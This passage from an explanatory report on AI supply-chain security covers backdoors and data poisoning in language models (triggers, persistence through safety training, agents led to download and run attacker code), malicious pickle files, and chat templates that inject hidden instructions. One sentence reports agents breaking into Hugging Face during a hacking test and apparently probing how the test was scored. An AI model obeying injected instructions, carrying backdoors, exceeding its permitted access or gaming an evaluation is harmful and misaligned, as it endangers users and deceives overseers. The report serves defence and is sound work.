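More aggressive fine-tuning does more incidental damage to a backdoor. On film reviews, raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 cut the flip rate from 100% to 65%. Using batches of eight examples instead of 32 made almost no difference by itself. With both changes, the flip rate was between 50% and 63%, depending on the attacker's data. But the same settings reduced accuracy from 92.9% to 90.9% in a model fine-tuned from a clean checkpoint. They also helped less against the toxic-comment backdoor, which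 still worked on 82% to 100% of comments. Neither adding a very small weight decay nor replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent affected the backdoor.

Kurita and colleagues suggest fine-tuning with a learning rate just below the point where training breaks down. That would be awkward for the team, since a small learning rate helps keep its model near the checkpoint and its training stable.

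### Checkpoints that expose fine-tuning data

Altered weights can also threaten the privacy of data used later for fine-tuning. Feng and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Privacy Backdoors* that an attacker can tamper with a pretrained model so that it stores recoverable copies of individual fine-tuning examples. They demonstrated this on several kinds of model, including transformers, the design behind BERT and most later language models.

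The attacker still needs some access to the fine-tuned model. If the team fine-tunes the classifier on confidential contracts and keeps it on its own computers, the attacker has nothing to examine. The danger is greater if the team publishes the classifier, perhaps believing that the weights reveal less than the documents would.

*Privacy Backdoors* (2024), a different paper with a confusingly similar title, describes a milder leak. Its attack makes it easier to tell whether a particular record was in the fine-tuning data, which can be damaging if, for example, everyone in the dataset has the same disease. The attack worked on image encoders and two common kinds of language model. The paper recommends that publishers provide checksums and that users insist on them, which would at least make it harder to pass off a modified copy as the original.

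One possible defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. In its simplest form, a training method $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

for every set $S$ of possible trained models and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding somebody's record can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is nearly 3,000 times, which hardly rules anything out.

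Developers often accept a large $\varepsilon$ because stronger privacy makes the model less accurate, and because they expect real attackers to learn much less than the guarantee allows. Feng and Tramèr found that this expectation is unsafe when the checkpoint comes from an untrusted source, because an attacker who has tampered with the weights can learn about as much as the guarantee allows.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

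The traffic-sign and BERT experiments show that ordinary accuracy tests miss backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether any test could be guaranteed to find them. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it.

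Let $h$ be a classifier from honest training, $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, and $T$ a test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a reasonable time,

$$\big|\Pr[T(h) = 1] - \Pr[T(\tilde h) = 1]\big|$$

is negligible. (Formally, "reasonable" means polynomial time, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the attacker uses longer keys.) A test that wrongly accuses 1% of honest classifiers would then accuse about 1% of backdoored ones.

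Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can put an undetectable backdoor into *any* classifier if the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though most of modern cryptography depends on them. The backdoor is triggered only by inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the key, so a tester has essentially no chance of finding such an input by trial and error.

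Someone who inspects the weights might spot the part of the model that checks signatures, because this construction doesn't hide it. They would then know that the model has a backdoor but still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

The theorems are much narrower for a tester who can see all the weights and the training data. They cover two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of fixed random weights, and only the output layer is trained. For one kind, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, an assumption that some modern encryption also relies on. For the other, it assumes that no efficient method can find a faint pattern hidden in a few coordinates of random data. In both cases, the attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers.

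These results don't prove that a backdoor in BERT would be undetectable to someone with its weights. BERT has many layers, all shaped by training, while Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result for simple networks as a proof of concept. If their assumptions hold, the theorems rule out a general test guaranteed to catch every backdoor in every model, but a test could still catch many of the backdoors people actually make.

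The same paper proves that an attacker can convert any network into one that computes exactly the same function but doesn't change at all under gradient descent, whatever the loss. The new network has one more layer and is only a constant factor larger. Any backdoor in it would survive any amount of fine-tuning by gradient descent. However, the useful parts couldn't change either, so a team that tried to fine-tune the whole network would probably notice that its weights never moved. The paper leaves open whether backdoors that are undetectable from the weights can also survive training.

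An attacker who only poisons data can't get the same protection from cryptography. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose secret trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. If the attack works, training on those examples has produced a model that can tell triggered inputs from ordinary ones. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and get an equally good copy of the rule. The attacker therefore can't protect the backdoor by choosing a rule too complicated for the defender to learn, because the model would fail to learn it too.

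Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit the argument. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was learnable, and stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

Kaneko's theorem applies only when the defender has examples that somebody has already identified as containing the trigger. A team that has never seen the backdoor activate has no such examples. The theorem is about working out the full rule from these examples, and it leaves open whether a defender can notice the backdoor in the first place.

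### The cost of altering web data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten popular datasets and found that poisoning a pre-training corpus could be very cheap, though it had long looked expensive in practice. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

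The price was low because publishers of such datasets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content. If a website's owner lets its domain name lapse, somebody else can buy it, and people who later download the dataset get whatever the new owner puts there. Carlini and colleagues supplied patches to the most popular downloading tool so that it could check whether content had changed since the publisher compiled the list.

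Carlini and colleagues also studied datasets built by copying a public site, such as Wikipedia, at regular intervals. Moderators usually undo vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before the copy can stay in the dataset permanently. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate from this work that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. If Wikipedia made up 1% of a training corpus, the altered text would be 0.065% of the corpus. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying pages in an unpredictable order, or delaying their inclusion until trusted moderators have had time to reverse bad edits.

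### Persistence through later training

Developers train a model further before releasing it as a chatbot, so an attacker who gets text into a corpus also needs the planted behaviour to survive that training. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it would. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning on good answers, followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

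Each model had one of four planted behaviours:

- Produce gibberish when the prompt contains a trigger.
- Repeat the text of the prompt when it contains a trigger, which could expose private instructions.
- Comply with harmful requests when they contain a trigger.
- Favour one product over another, or state a false fact, without any trigger.

All the planted behaviours except compliance with harmful requests persisted, meaning that the final models still differed measurably from unpoisoned ones. The gibberish backdoor was the most reliable and worked on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Without the trigger, the output of those models was as fluent as that of clean ones. The gibberish behaviour also persisted when only 0.001% of the corpus was poisoned. Among the models with planted beliefs, one with 7 billion weights produced the claim that Texas was smaller than California.

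The failure of the harmful-request backdoor fits the earlier explanation of why backdoors survive. Safety training contains many harmful requests followed by refusals, so it directly trains the model not to comply, even though the trigger never appears. Hardly anything in ordinary chatbot training discourages gibberish after a strange string of characters. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

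Their result also seems to conflict with a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and others, in which harmful backdoors survived safety training. But Hubinger's team planted their backdoors by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of malicious data. Someone who only posts text on the web can't do that, because it requires control over the developer's later training or the weights themselves.

### Why 250 documents were enough

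A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens in Zhang and colleagues' corpus and would be a billion in a corpus of a trillion. If attackers always needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, usually on about 20 tokens per weight. Each training corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. They trained 72 models in total, with three random seeds for each configuration and extra runs that varied the amount of clean data for the smaller models.

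The attack was again meant to make models produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an increase of 50 as a success. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

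The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share was therefore

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

Poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the model with 600 million weights, about 22 times the share for the larger model, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. An attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the same length to poison 0.1% of the larger corpus.

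This makes sense if clean text does little to counteract the trigger. A model trained on a billion more ordinary documents learns more about language, but none of those documents shows what should follow the trigger. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which could offset any dilution of the poisoned data.

Souly and colleagues got similar results with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they added the poisoned data halfway through the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed, which matters for companies that buy fine-tuning data from contractors.

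However, further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. After the language-switching attack had reached nearly 100% success, the researchers continued pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the success rate slowly fell. It fell at different speeds depending on how they had mixed the poisoned data into training, but three such runs were too few to show a pattern.

The figure of 250 is easy to overstate because it comes from one very simple behaviour, in models with at most 13 billion weights. The researchers tested these models straight after pre-training, without putting them through realistic safety training. Gibberish can make a service useless when somebody types the trigger, but it doesn't give the attacker control over what the model does.

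### Backdoored agents in 2026

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous backdoor in models that operate a computer by writing commands. It made the models download and run a program from the attacker's website. The researchers poisoned only the pre-training corpus, again 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. Later training used clean data and included supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

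One trigger was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to put where the model would read it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in that company's normal work. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the finished model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Weights | Company name in a file path | Unusual characters |
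|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Counting one success in 32 attempts as a success produces high figures. If every prompt had the same chance of success, a rate of about 8% per attempt would produce 92.7%. The measure is still reasonable for software that runs all day for many users, since the attacker needs only one success.

Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they did about as well as clean models on standard tests. The backdoor was also hard to see in the base model. It appeared after supervised fine-tuning taught the model to work in the format of a computer agent, and later training stages hardly changed it. For the largest model and the company trigger, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of training. A developer who tested only the downloaded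 checkpoint could therefore miss a backdoor that their own clean fine-tuning would bring out.

This experiment doesn't fully replicate the 250-document result, because all three models trained on the same amount of text. It therefore can't show whether the required number of documents stays constant as the corpus grows. It suggests that more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned data. In one run of the largest model with the unusual characters, Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 poisoned documents, 0.0005% of the corpus. These contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study. The model issued the harmful command for only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

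The comparison is rough because the 2026 models also went through realistic later training, and it rests on a single random seed. A run with 20 times as much poison did slightly worse, at 0.8%. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, since success rose with size in every configuration. But four billion weights is still far below the size of the leading models, and the planted command was a fixed string. Nobody has yet shown that poisoned web text can produce behaviour that adapts to context, such as adding a different subtle flaw to each program a model writes.

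Another 2026 study, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan's *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, is about the general damage that bad data does to a model and involves no backdoors. If $\epsilon$ is the poisoned share of the corpus, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ vary with the model's size and the length of training. A smooth loss would normally give $a = 2$, so that halving the poison would quarter the damage, but the measured exponents weren't whole numbers. The formula helps explain why a publisher shouldn't expect a few hundred bad documents to show up in a model's overall quality. Even if the damage were only proportional to the share, going from 1% to 0.00016% would make it 6,250 times smaller.

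### Laboratory demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers made all the backdoored models described here for their own experiments, and none of these studies reports a backdoor that a real attacker put into a released model. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real case of anyone poisoning a web-scale dataset. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a model that had gone through realistic later training.

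Hu and colleagues came closer by following the backdoor to a working agent. But they put the poisoned documents directly into the corpus, while a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's crawlers and filters. They cite work from the same year by Victoria Graf and others, who found that planted content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines. Nobody in these studies has both planted documents through a web crawl and followed the resulting backdoor to a working agent with the same model.

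Putting a backdoor in the weights has fewer obstacles than poisoning training data. Kurita and colleagues' attack needs no crawler, and the attacker can test the model in advance, so the main difficulty is persuading people to download it. Gu and colleagues looked at how people obtained pretrained models in 2017 and found that the process often gave an attacker the chance to substitute a backdoored one.

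The lack of confirmed cases in these studies is hard to interpret. The backdoored models usually passed ordinary tests, so a real backdoor could go unnoticed unless somebody happened to use the trigger or searched for it with specialised detection tools. On the other hand, criminals may have little use for a model that writes gibberish or misclassifies film reviews. Someone who wants to take over the team's computers can hide ordinary malicious code in the model's files, which requires no machine learning.

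## Malicious code in model repositories

Malicious code in a model's files can run as soon as somebody loads the model. The code usually has the same access to the computer as that person, which for the team could include saved passwords and all 3,700 sentence pairs. Later fine-tuning can't undo the damage, and the model may still work normally.

Most of a downloaded model is data, but four parts of a repository can lead to code running on the user's machine: weights in Python's pickle format, Python code supplied with the model, configuration files and chat templates.

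### Pickle files

Most machine-learning software uses the programming language Python, which has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calls to functions. To restore a saved date, for example, Python might call a date-making function with the year, month and day. An attacker can write a file that instead calls a function for running system commands, and Python will run the attacker's command while loading the file, before the user can tell whether it contains a working model.

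PyTorch's usual file format relies on pickle. The library's weights-only mode loads arrays of numbers and a few basic types, and blocks all other imports. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, point out that this partly moves the problem elsewhere, because the user still has to get the code that describes the model's design separately. Standard software already includes this code for BERT and its relatives, but the code for a new design may come from the same stranger as the weights.

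In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious PyTorch models on Hugging Face that exploited pickle, and named the case nullifAI. The code opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone remotely run commands on the victim's computer. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), screenshots suggest that the models had been online for more than eight months.

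The two malicious models on Hugging Face may not have been seriously meant to reach victims. Neither imitated a popular model, and Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method. But researchers at JFrog, another security company, noted that test uploads usually avoid causing harm, while these two left users' machines open to interference. Hugging Face removed both models and improved its scanner.

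### Safetensors and other data formats

Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, stores only arrays of numbers. Each file starts with a short header that gives the name, shape and position of every array, followed by the numbers. The loading software copies the numbers into memory without running any instructions from the file, so the pickle attack doesn't work.

The safetensors format protects only the loading of the weights. A safetensors file can still hold backdoored weights, and the rest of the repository may include Python code, a configuration file and a chat template.

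A format based on plain data is not necessarily safe either. Digregorio and colleagues examined Keras's safe mode and Skops, which both advertised secure loading of complete models. Keras is a library for building neural networks, and Skops stores models from the scikit-learn library. Both describe a model's design in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data.

Researchers found six previously unknown flaws, each of which allowed a crafted model to run any code. A JSON configuration file can't run by itself, but it can contain the name of a function. If the loading software looks up and calls that function, the file can cause code to run, much as a pickle file can.

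Keras's developers fixed the first flaw by restricting which modules a file could import, but the researchers then found a way to misuse functions inside Keras itself. They also found that safe mode silently had no effect on an older file format. Google's security team declined to fix that flaw, saying it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", but Keras's developers later fixed it. In the researchers' survey of practitioners, labels such as "safe" strongly affected how secure people thought a format was.

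The table summarises their comparison. TensorFlow is another library for neural networks, and ONNX is a format for moving models between libraries.

| Format or setting | What the file contains | Protection against an attacker's code |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle without restrictions | Potentially the whole model | None |
| PyTorch, weights only | Weights | Accepts only a few types of object |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of calculations | None for untrusted models |
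| Keras, safe mode | Whole model | Blocks some embedded code, but had several flaws |
| Skops | Whole model | Asks the user to approve unfamiliar types, but had several flaws |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph of calculations | Limits the graph to a set of known operations |

ONNX is safer partly because it can express less, which makes it useful for running a finished model but awkward for training one further.

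### Code that comes with the model

Some models come with their own code because the standard software doesn't support their design. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading language models, has a setting called `trust_remote_code` that allows this code to run. The publisher's code can then do anything the user can do on that machine.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). New repositories with custom code peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, which the researchers link to the release of Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 that month.

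The researchers collected 128,487 Python files from five hubs and found that 67,009 could run during loading. They checked those files with four tools. Three flag careless or insecure programming, and the fourth, YARA, flags patterns associated with malware. The table gives the results for Hugging Face.

| Tool | Repositories flagged | Most common type of finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 | Assertions, which stop a program if a condition is false |
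| Semgrep | 1,691 | Unsafe loading of saved objects |
| CodeQL | 1,894 | Comparisons whose timing might reveal a secret |
| YARA | 2,562 | A pattern that identifies a type of 3D graphics file |

These numbers are poor evidence of malice. An assertion is usually harmless. The graphics pattern made up 83% of YARA's matches, and Siddiq and colleagues conclude that YARA mostly identified file types rather than malware. The Semgrep results are more worrying, because an honest publisher's code can still load a pickle file that someone else has tampered with.

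The researchers also read 612 online discussions among developers. One misunderstanding was that `trust_remote_code` only lets the software read information about the model.

As of October 2025, the five hubs offered very different levels of protection. Hugging Face was the only one with documented automatic malware scanning. It also gave some organisations a verified badge, which confirmed the publisher's identity but not the safety of the code. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed every contribution, which is easier with 16 repositories than with Hugging Face's two million. PyTorch Hub asked users whether they trusted a repository. None of the five ran custom code in full isolation from the rest of the computer.

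### A trust check in the wrong place

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off helps only if the software applies the setting to every file it runs. In August 2026, Gal Zaban and Ido Shani of Zafran Labs described three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. According to The Hacker News, each flaw could let a malicious repository run code even when the user had not allowed it.

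Diffusers fetched a model in two steps and checked for untrusted code only in the first. Code that the check missed could still reach the loading software in the second step. In one of the three flaws, an attacker could change the configuration between the steps, so the software checked one version of the repository and loaded another.

Version 0.38.0 of Diffusers had fixed all three flaws in early May, about three months before their public disclosure. The flaws affected users of custom pipelines, code that changes how Diffusers runs a model. Diffusers had more than 8.1 million downloads in July 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many people used custom pipelines or still had an old version.

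### Chat templates

The chat template, which marks who wrote each message in a conversation, is a small program written in Jinja2. It can test conditions and add text. In GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, the template is stored inside the model file.

A badly designed loader might let a template run ordinary Python code. JFrog knows of only one public case involving GGUF files, a flaw in llama-cpp-python, which is a library for running such models. Version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw.

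A template can also do harm without any flaw in the loader. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) showed that an attacker can use a template to add instructions that the user doesn't see to the model's input. For example, a template might add "recommend this website" whenever a user asks about banking.

In *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, Fogel (2026) extended the tests to 18 models and four programs for running them. According to a summary by NHI Mgmt Group, poisoned templates cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% and could make models include an attacker's web addresses more than 90% of the time.

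A poisoned template can work much like a backdoor in the weights, but the attacker doesn't have to train anything. The template is also easier to find, because it is a short text that a user can compare with the original developer's version, while nobody can read 355 million weights.

Switching to safetensors doesn't solve this problem. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃) cites a warning from Spectrum Security that models in that format depend on separate template files, which an attacker can also poison. The team's sentence classifier has no chat template, so this attack can't affect it.

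### Five malicious repositories

In November 2026, a researcher found attackers using chat templates in this way. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the Malspark project's scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious repositories, with 2,428 downloads in total. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, so about one GGUF repository in 45,000 was malicious.

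The account Mir2k had published two of the five, both advertised as "uncensored" models. Each file had a Windows program attached after the weights, in a place that model-loading software never reads. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and give an attacker control of the computer, but it couldn't start by itself.

On 26 November, the account changed the chat templates so that the models began every reply with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would unpack and start the hidden program. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) points out that people who had downloaded the models earlier had the program on their computers but not the altered template.

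Press reports disagree about when the two models appeared. Faisal gives 22 and 24 November, while Head Topics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* gives 14 and 16 November. Both date the template change to 26 November, so the models were online for between two and 12 days before the attacker activated them. A user who had found nothing wrong in the original template would have needed to read it again after the update.

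The other three repositories came from an account called timdedid and contained identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. Their templates targeted AI agents that can run commands on a computer. When a message included a common phrase such as "What is", the template added a false instruction to download and run a script. An agent allowed to run commands without asking could have followed the instruction without the user copying anything. Düzgün couldn't obtain the script, so it is unclear what it would have done.

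The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 "victims", but that figure counts downloads. One person can download a model several times, and early copies of the Mir2k models lacked the altered template. Later users also had to run the command. The number of infected computers could be far lower, and nobody has published an estimate.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, when KIberblick checked them (*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, 2026). One of the timdedid files was still available from Ollama, another model distributor, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick identified it by its checksum, which matched that of the malicious file.

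### Lookalike names and abandoned accounts

An attacker also has to persuade people to download the model, and a familiar name helps. In May 2026, a repository called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its model card almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository included a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. Users had to run the script themselves, but this might not have seemed strange because many models come with setup instructions.

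The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. It had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026), though somebody had probably inflated both numbers to make it look trustworthy. Researchers then found a similar script in six more repositories, some with the names of well-known models in their titles. A high download count is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, especially if the repository is new.

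*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, by a researcher who uses the name halaali198, describes a fake Qwen2 model that appeared on 27 March 2026. Much like the nullifAI models, it used a pickle file to open a reverse shell. The researcher reported it to Hugging Face three days later.

Some attackers use the hub only for advertising. JFrog found 3,501 fake Spaces (web pages for hosting applications on Hugging Face) and at least 201 model repositories connected with the same campaign. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* explains that the pages promised tools for cheating in the game Roblox and sent visitors to other sites that tricked them into installing malware. The danger came from following these links rather than from loading a model, and some of the model repositories were empty.

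Attackers can also take over a name that people already use. Software usually finds a model on a hub by the publisher's account name and the model's name. If a publisher deletes an account and the hub lets someone else register the name, the new owner can put a different model at the old address. Existing programs will then download the replacement, and users won't see a misspelling because the name is unchanged. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, drew attention to this risk in 2025. Lapsed domain names create the same weakness in image datasets.

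A program can avoid this by requesting an exact revision of the model, identified by a kind of checksum. If the new owner has changed the files, the download fails.

### How flagged models spread

Malicious code in a weights file spreads differently from a backdoor in the weights themselves. Code hidden in the original pickle file can run on the computer of whoever fine-tunes the model, but it usually won't reach people who download the fine-tuned version, because the software normally saves the result to a new weights file. Custom code and chat templates are more likely to spread, because developers often copy them into the new repository.

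Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged. They found:

- References to 3,757 of the models in 5,040 software projects on GitHub.
- 185 software packages from projects that refer to them.
- 419 models fine-tuned from them, of which 43 were themselves flagged.
- References to them in 1,239 Spaces.

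One flagged sentiment classifier had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub projects. Other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it, and only four of those had switched to safetensors.

A flag doesn't prove that anyone planted malware. The flagged model with the most references was a Hugging Face test file, which developers mainly use to check their own software. Some references may also be in code that no one runs anymore.

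However, the study suggests that developers take few precautions. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models, and none of the patterns included a check on where the model came from. Some developers had explicitly switched on `trust_remote_code` for a flagged model.

### Comparing the counts

Published counts of dangerous models range from five to more than 50,000, largely because the scans looked for different things.

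| Count | What it includes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 51,700 models | Any unsafe or suspicious feature, as of April 2025 | Protect AI, cited by Digregorio and colleagues |
| 36,697 repositories | Custom code, whether harmful or not | Siddiq and colleagues |
| 16,977 models | Entries in Protect AI's threat database, as of January 2026 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| 91 models | Malicious models found in three months of monitoring | Earlier research cited by Digregorio and colleagues |
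| 5 repositories | Malicious GGUF repositories in November 2026 | Düzgün |

The 51,700 models in Protect AI's count contained 352,000 separate issues, but this total includes anything suspicious, and a model can have several issues. Düzgün's count, by contrast, covers only GGUF files, so it does not measure how many malicious pickle files were on the hub at the time. These figures do not show that malicious models had nearly disappeared by November 2026.

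Old figures can also make a problem appear to be growing. The Next Web (2026) wrote in May that the threat on Hugging Face had "scaled", citing a Protect AI scan that was already a year old. One count can't show a trend, and the hub grew over the same period. To measure growth, somebody would have to repeat the scan with the same rules and divide each count by the number of models.

### The hub as a single point of failure

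Most of these attackers had to publish a new repository and persuade people to choose it. Siddiq and colleagues point out that an attacker who took over a respected publisher's account could put malicious code into a model that people already trust. The name, badge and download count would be genuine. An attacker might also tamper with the copy saved on a user's computer after the first download, and the version on the hub would still look clean.

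A break-in at the hub could be worse, since one intruder might be able to reach many publishers' files. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. For an intruder who wanted to infect users, a popular base model would have been an obvious target.

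The team can limit its exposure to a later break-in by keeping its own copy of the files it has checked instead of downloading them each time the program runs. This doesn't help if the first copy was malicious.

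## Undisclosed origins of models and training data

A file with no malicious code in it may still come with very little information about how anyone made it. Each missing part of a model's provenance creates its own risks:

- Publisher. The team has nobody to ask about a fault and may never hear about a correction. It also can't tell an honest developer from an impostor.
- Base model. The base model's licence may forbid what the team plans to do, and its faults may have carried over. The team might also buy a second model as a backup without realising that both have the same base, so that one fault could affect both.
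- Training data. If the team's held-out pairs were in the corpus, the measured test error will be too low.
- Steps. Merging, quantisation or further fine-tuning may have weakened the original's safety training, so test results published for the original may not hold for the copy.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Some publishers state which base model they used. On Hugging Face, they can add a tag to identify the parent and specify whether the new model is a fine-tuned model, an adapter, a merged model or a quantised copy. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) downloaded the tags of all 1.86 million models then on the hub and linked models to their declared parents.

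One of the resulting trees starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models. Of these, 18 come directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantisation. Only two of those 18 have descendants, but the tree still spans five generations. Some other trees are nearly 40 generations deep, so information can be lost at many points.

The trees contain only the links that publishers chose to declare. A model with no declared parent might be a true base model, or its publisher might have left out the tag. Other information on the page is a poor substitute. Laufer and colleagues compared the models' tags and found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, so searching for the most similar description would often find a sibling instead of the parent.

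About 67% of the models had a model card, which leaves more than 600,000 without one. The median card had about 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. Missing cards were much more common among models with no declared relatives, whose origins are the hardest to work out. Models in family trees nearly always had a card, but a derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derived models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

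A derived model's licence can also differ from its parent's. This was true of 15% of 320,065 links between parent and child models, or about 48,000. Most changes were to a more permissive licence. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement. When models derived from Gemma changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has those terms.

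Many permissive licences let people release modified versions under other terms, so a changed licence isn't always a breach. Some of the tags may also be mistakes. But if a parent's licence forbids commercial use, a derived model's MIT tag doesn't give the team permission to sell that model. The team needs to check the licence of every ancestor, which it can only do if the parent of each model is on record.

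The percentages come from a single snapshot, and the hub has grown quickly since then. The Malspark scan of November 2026 covered 3.27 million public repositories, about 76% more than the 2025 study did.

### Comparing two sets of weights

If a publisher leaves out the base model or lies about it, comparing weights can still reveal it. Shuffling the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what a network computes. Neither random starting weights nor the usual training methods favour any particular order, so there is no reason to expect unit 5 in one model to resemble unit 5 in another that started from separate random weights. Fine-tuning leaves the units in their places, so a model and its fine-tuned version still match position by position.

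Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. Take the same layer from both models, and list the weights that lead into each of its $h$ hidden units.
2. Pair each unit in the first model with a different unit in the second, so that the paired lists are as similar as possible overall.
3. Write $\pi(i)$ for the partner of unit $i$, and measure how closely the pairing follows the original order:

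$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i) - i)^2}{h(h^2 - 1)}$$

4. Convert $r$ into a p-value, the probability of a value at least this high if the models were unrelated, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

$r$ equals 1 if every unit pairs with its own counterpart, and should be close to zero for unrelated models. Llama 2's 7-billion-weight model has 11,008 hidden units in each of these layers, so even an $r$ of 0.05 in one layer would occur by chance less than once in ten million comparisons.

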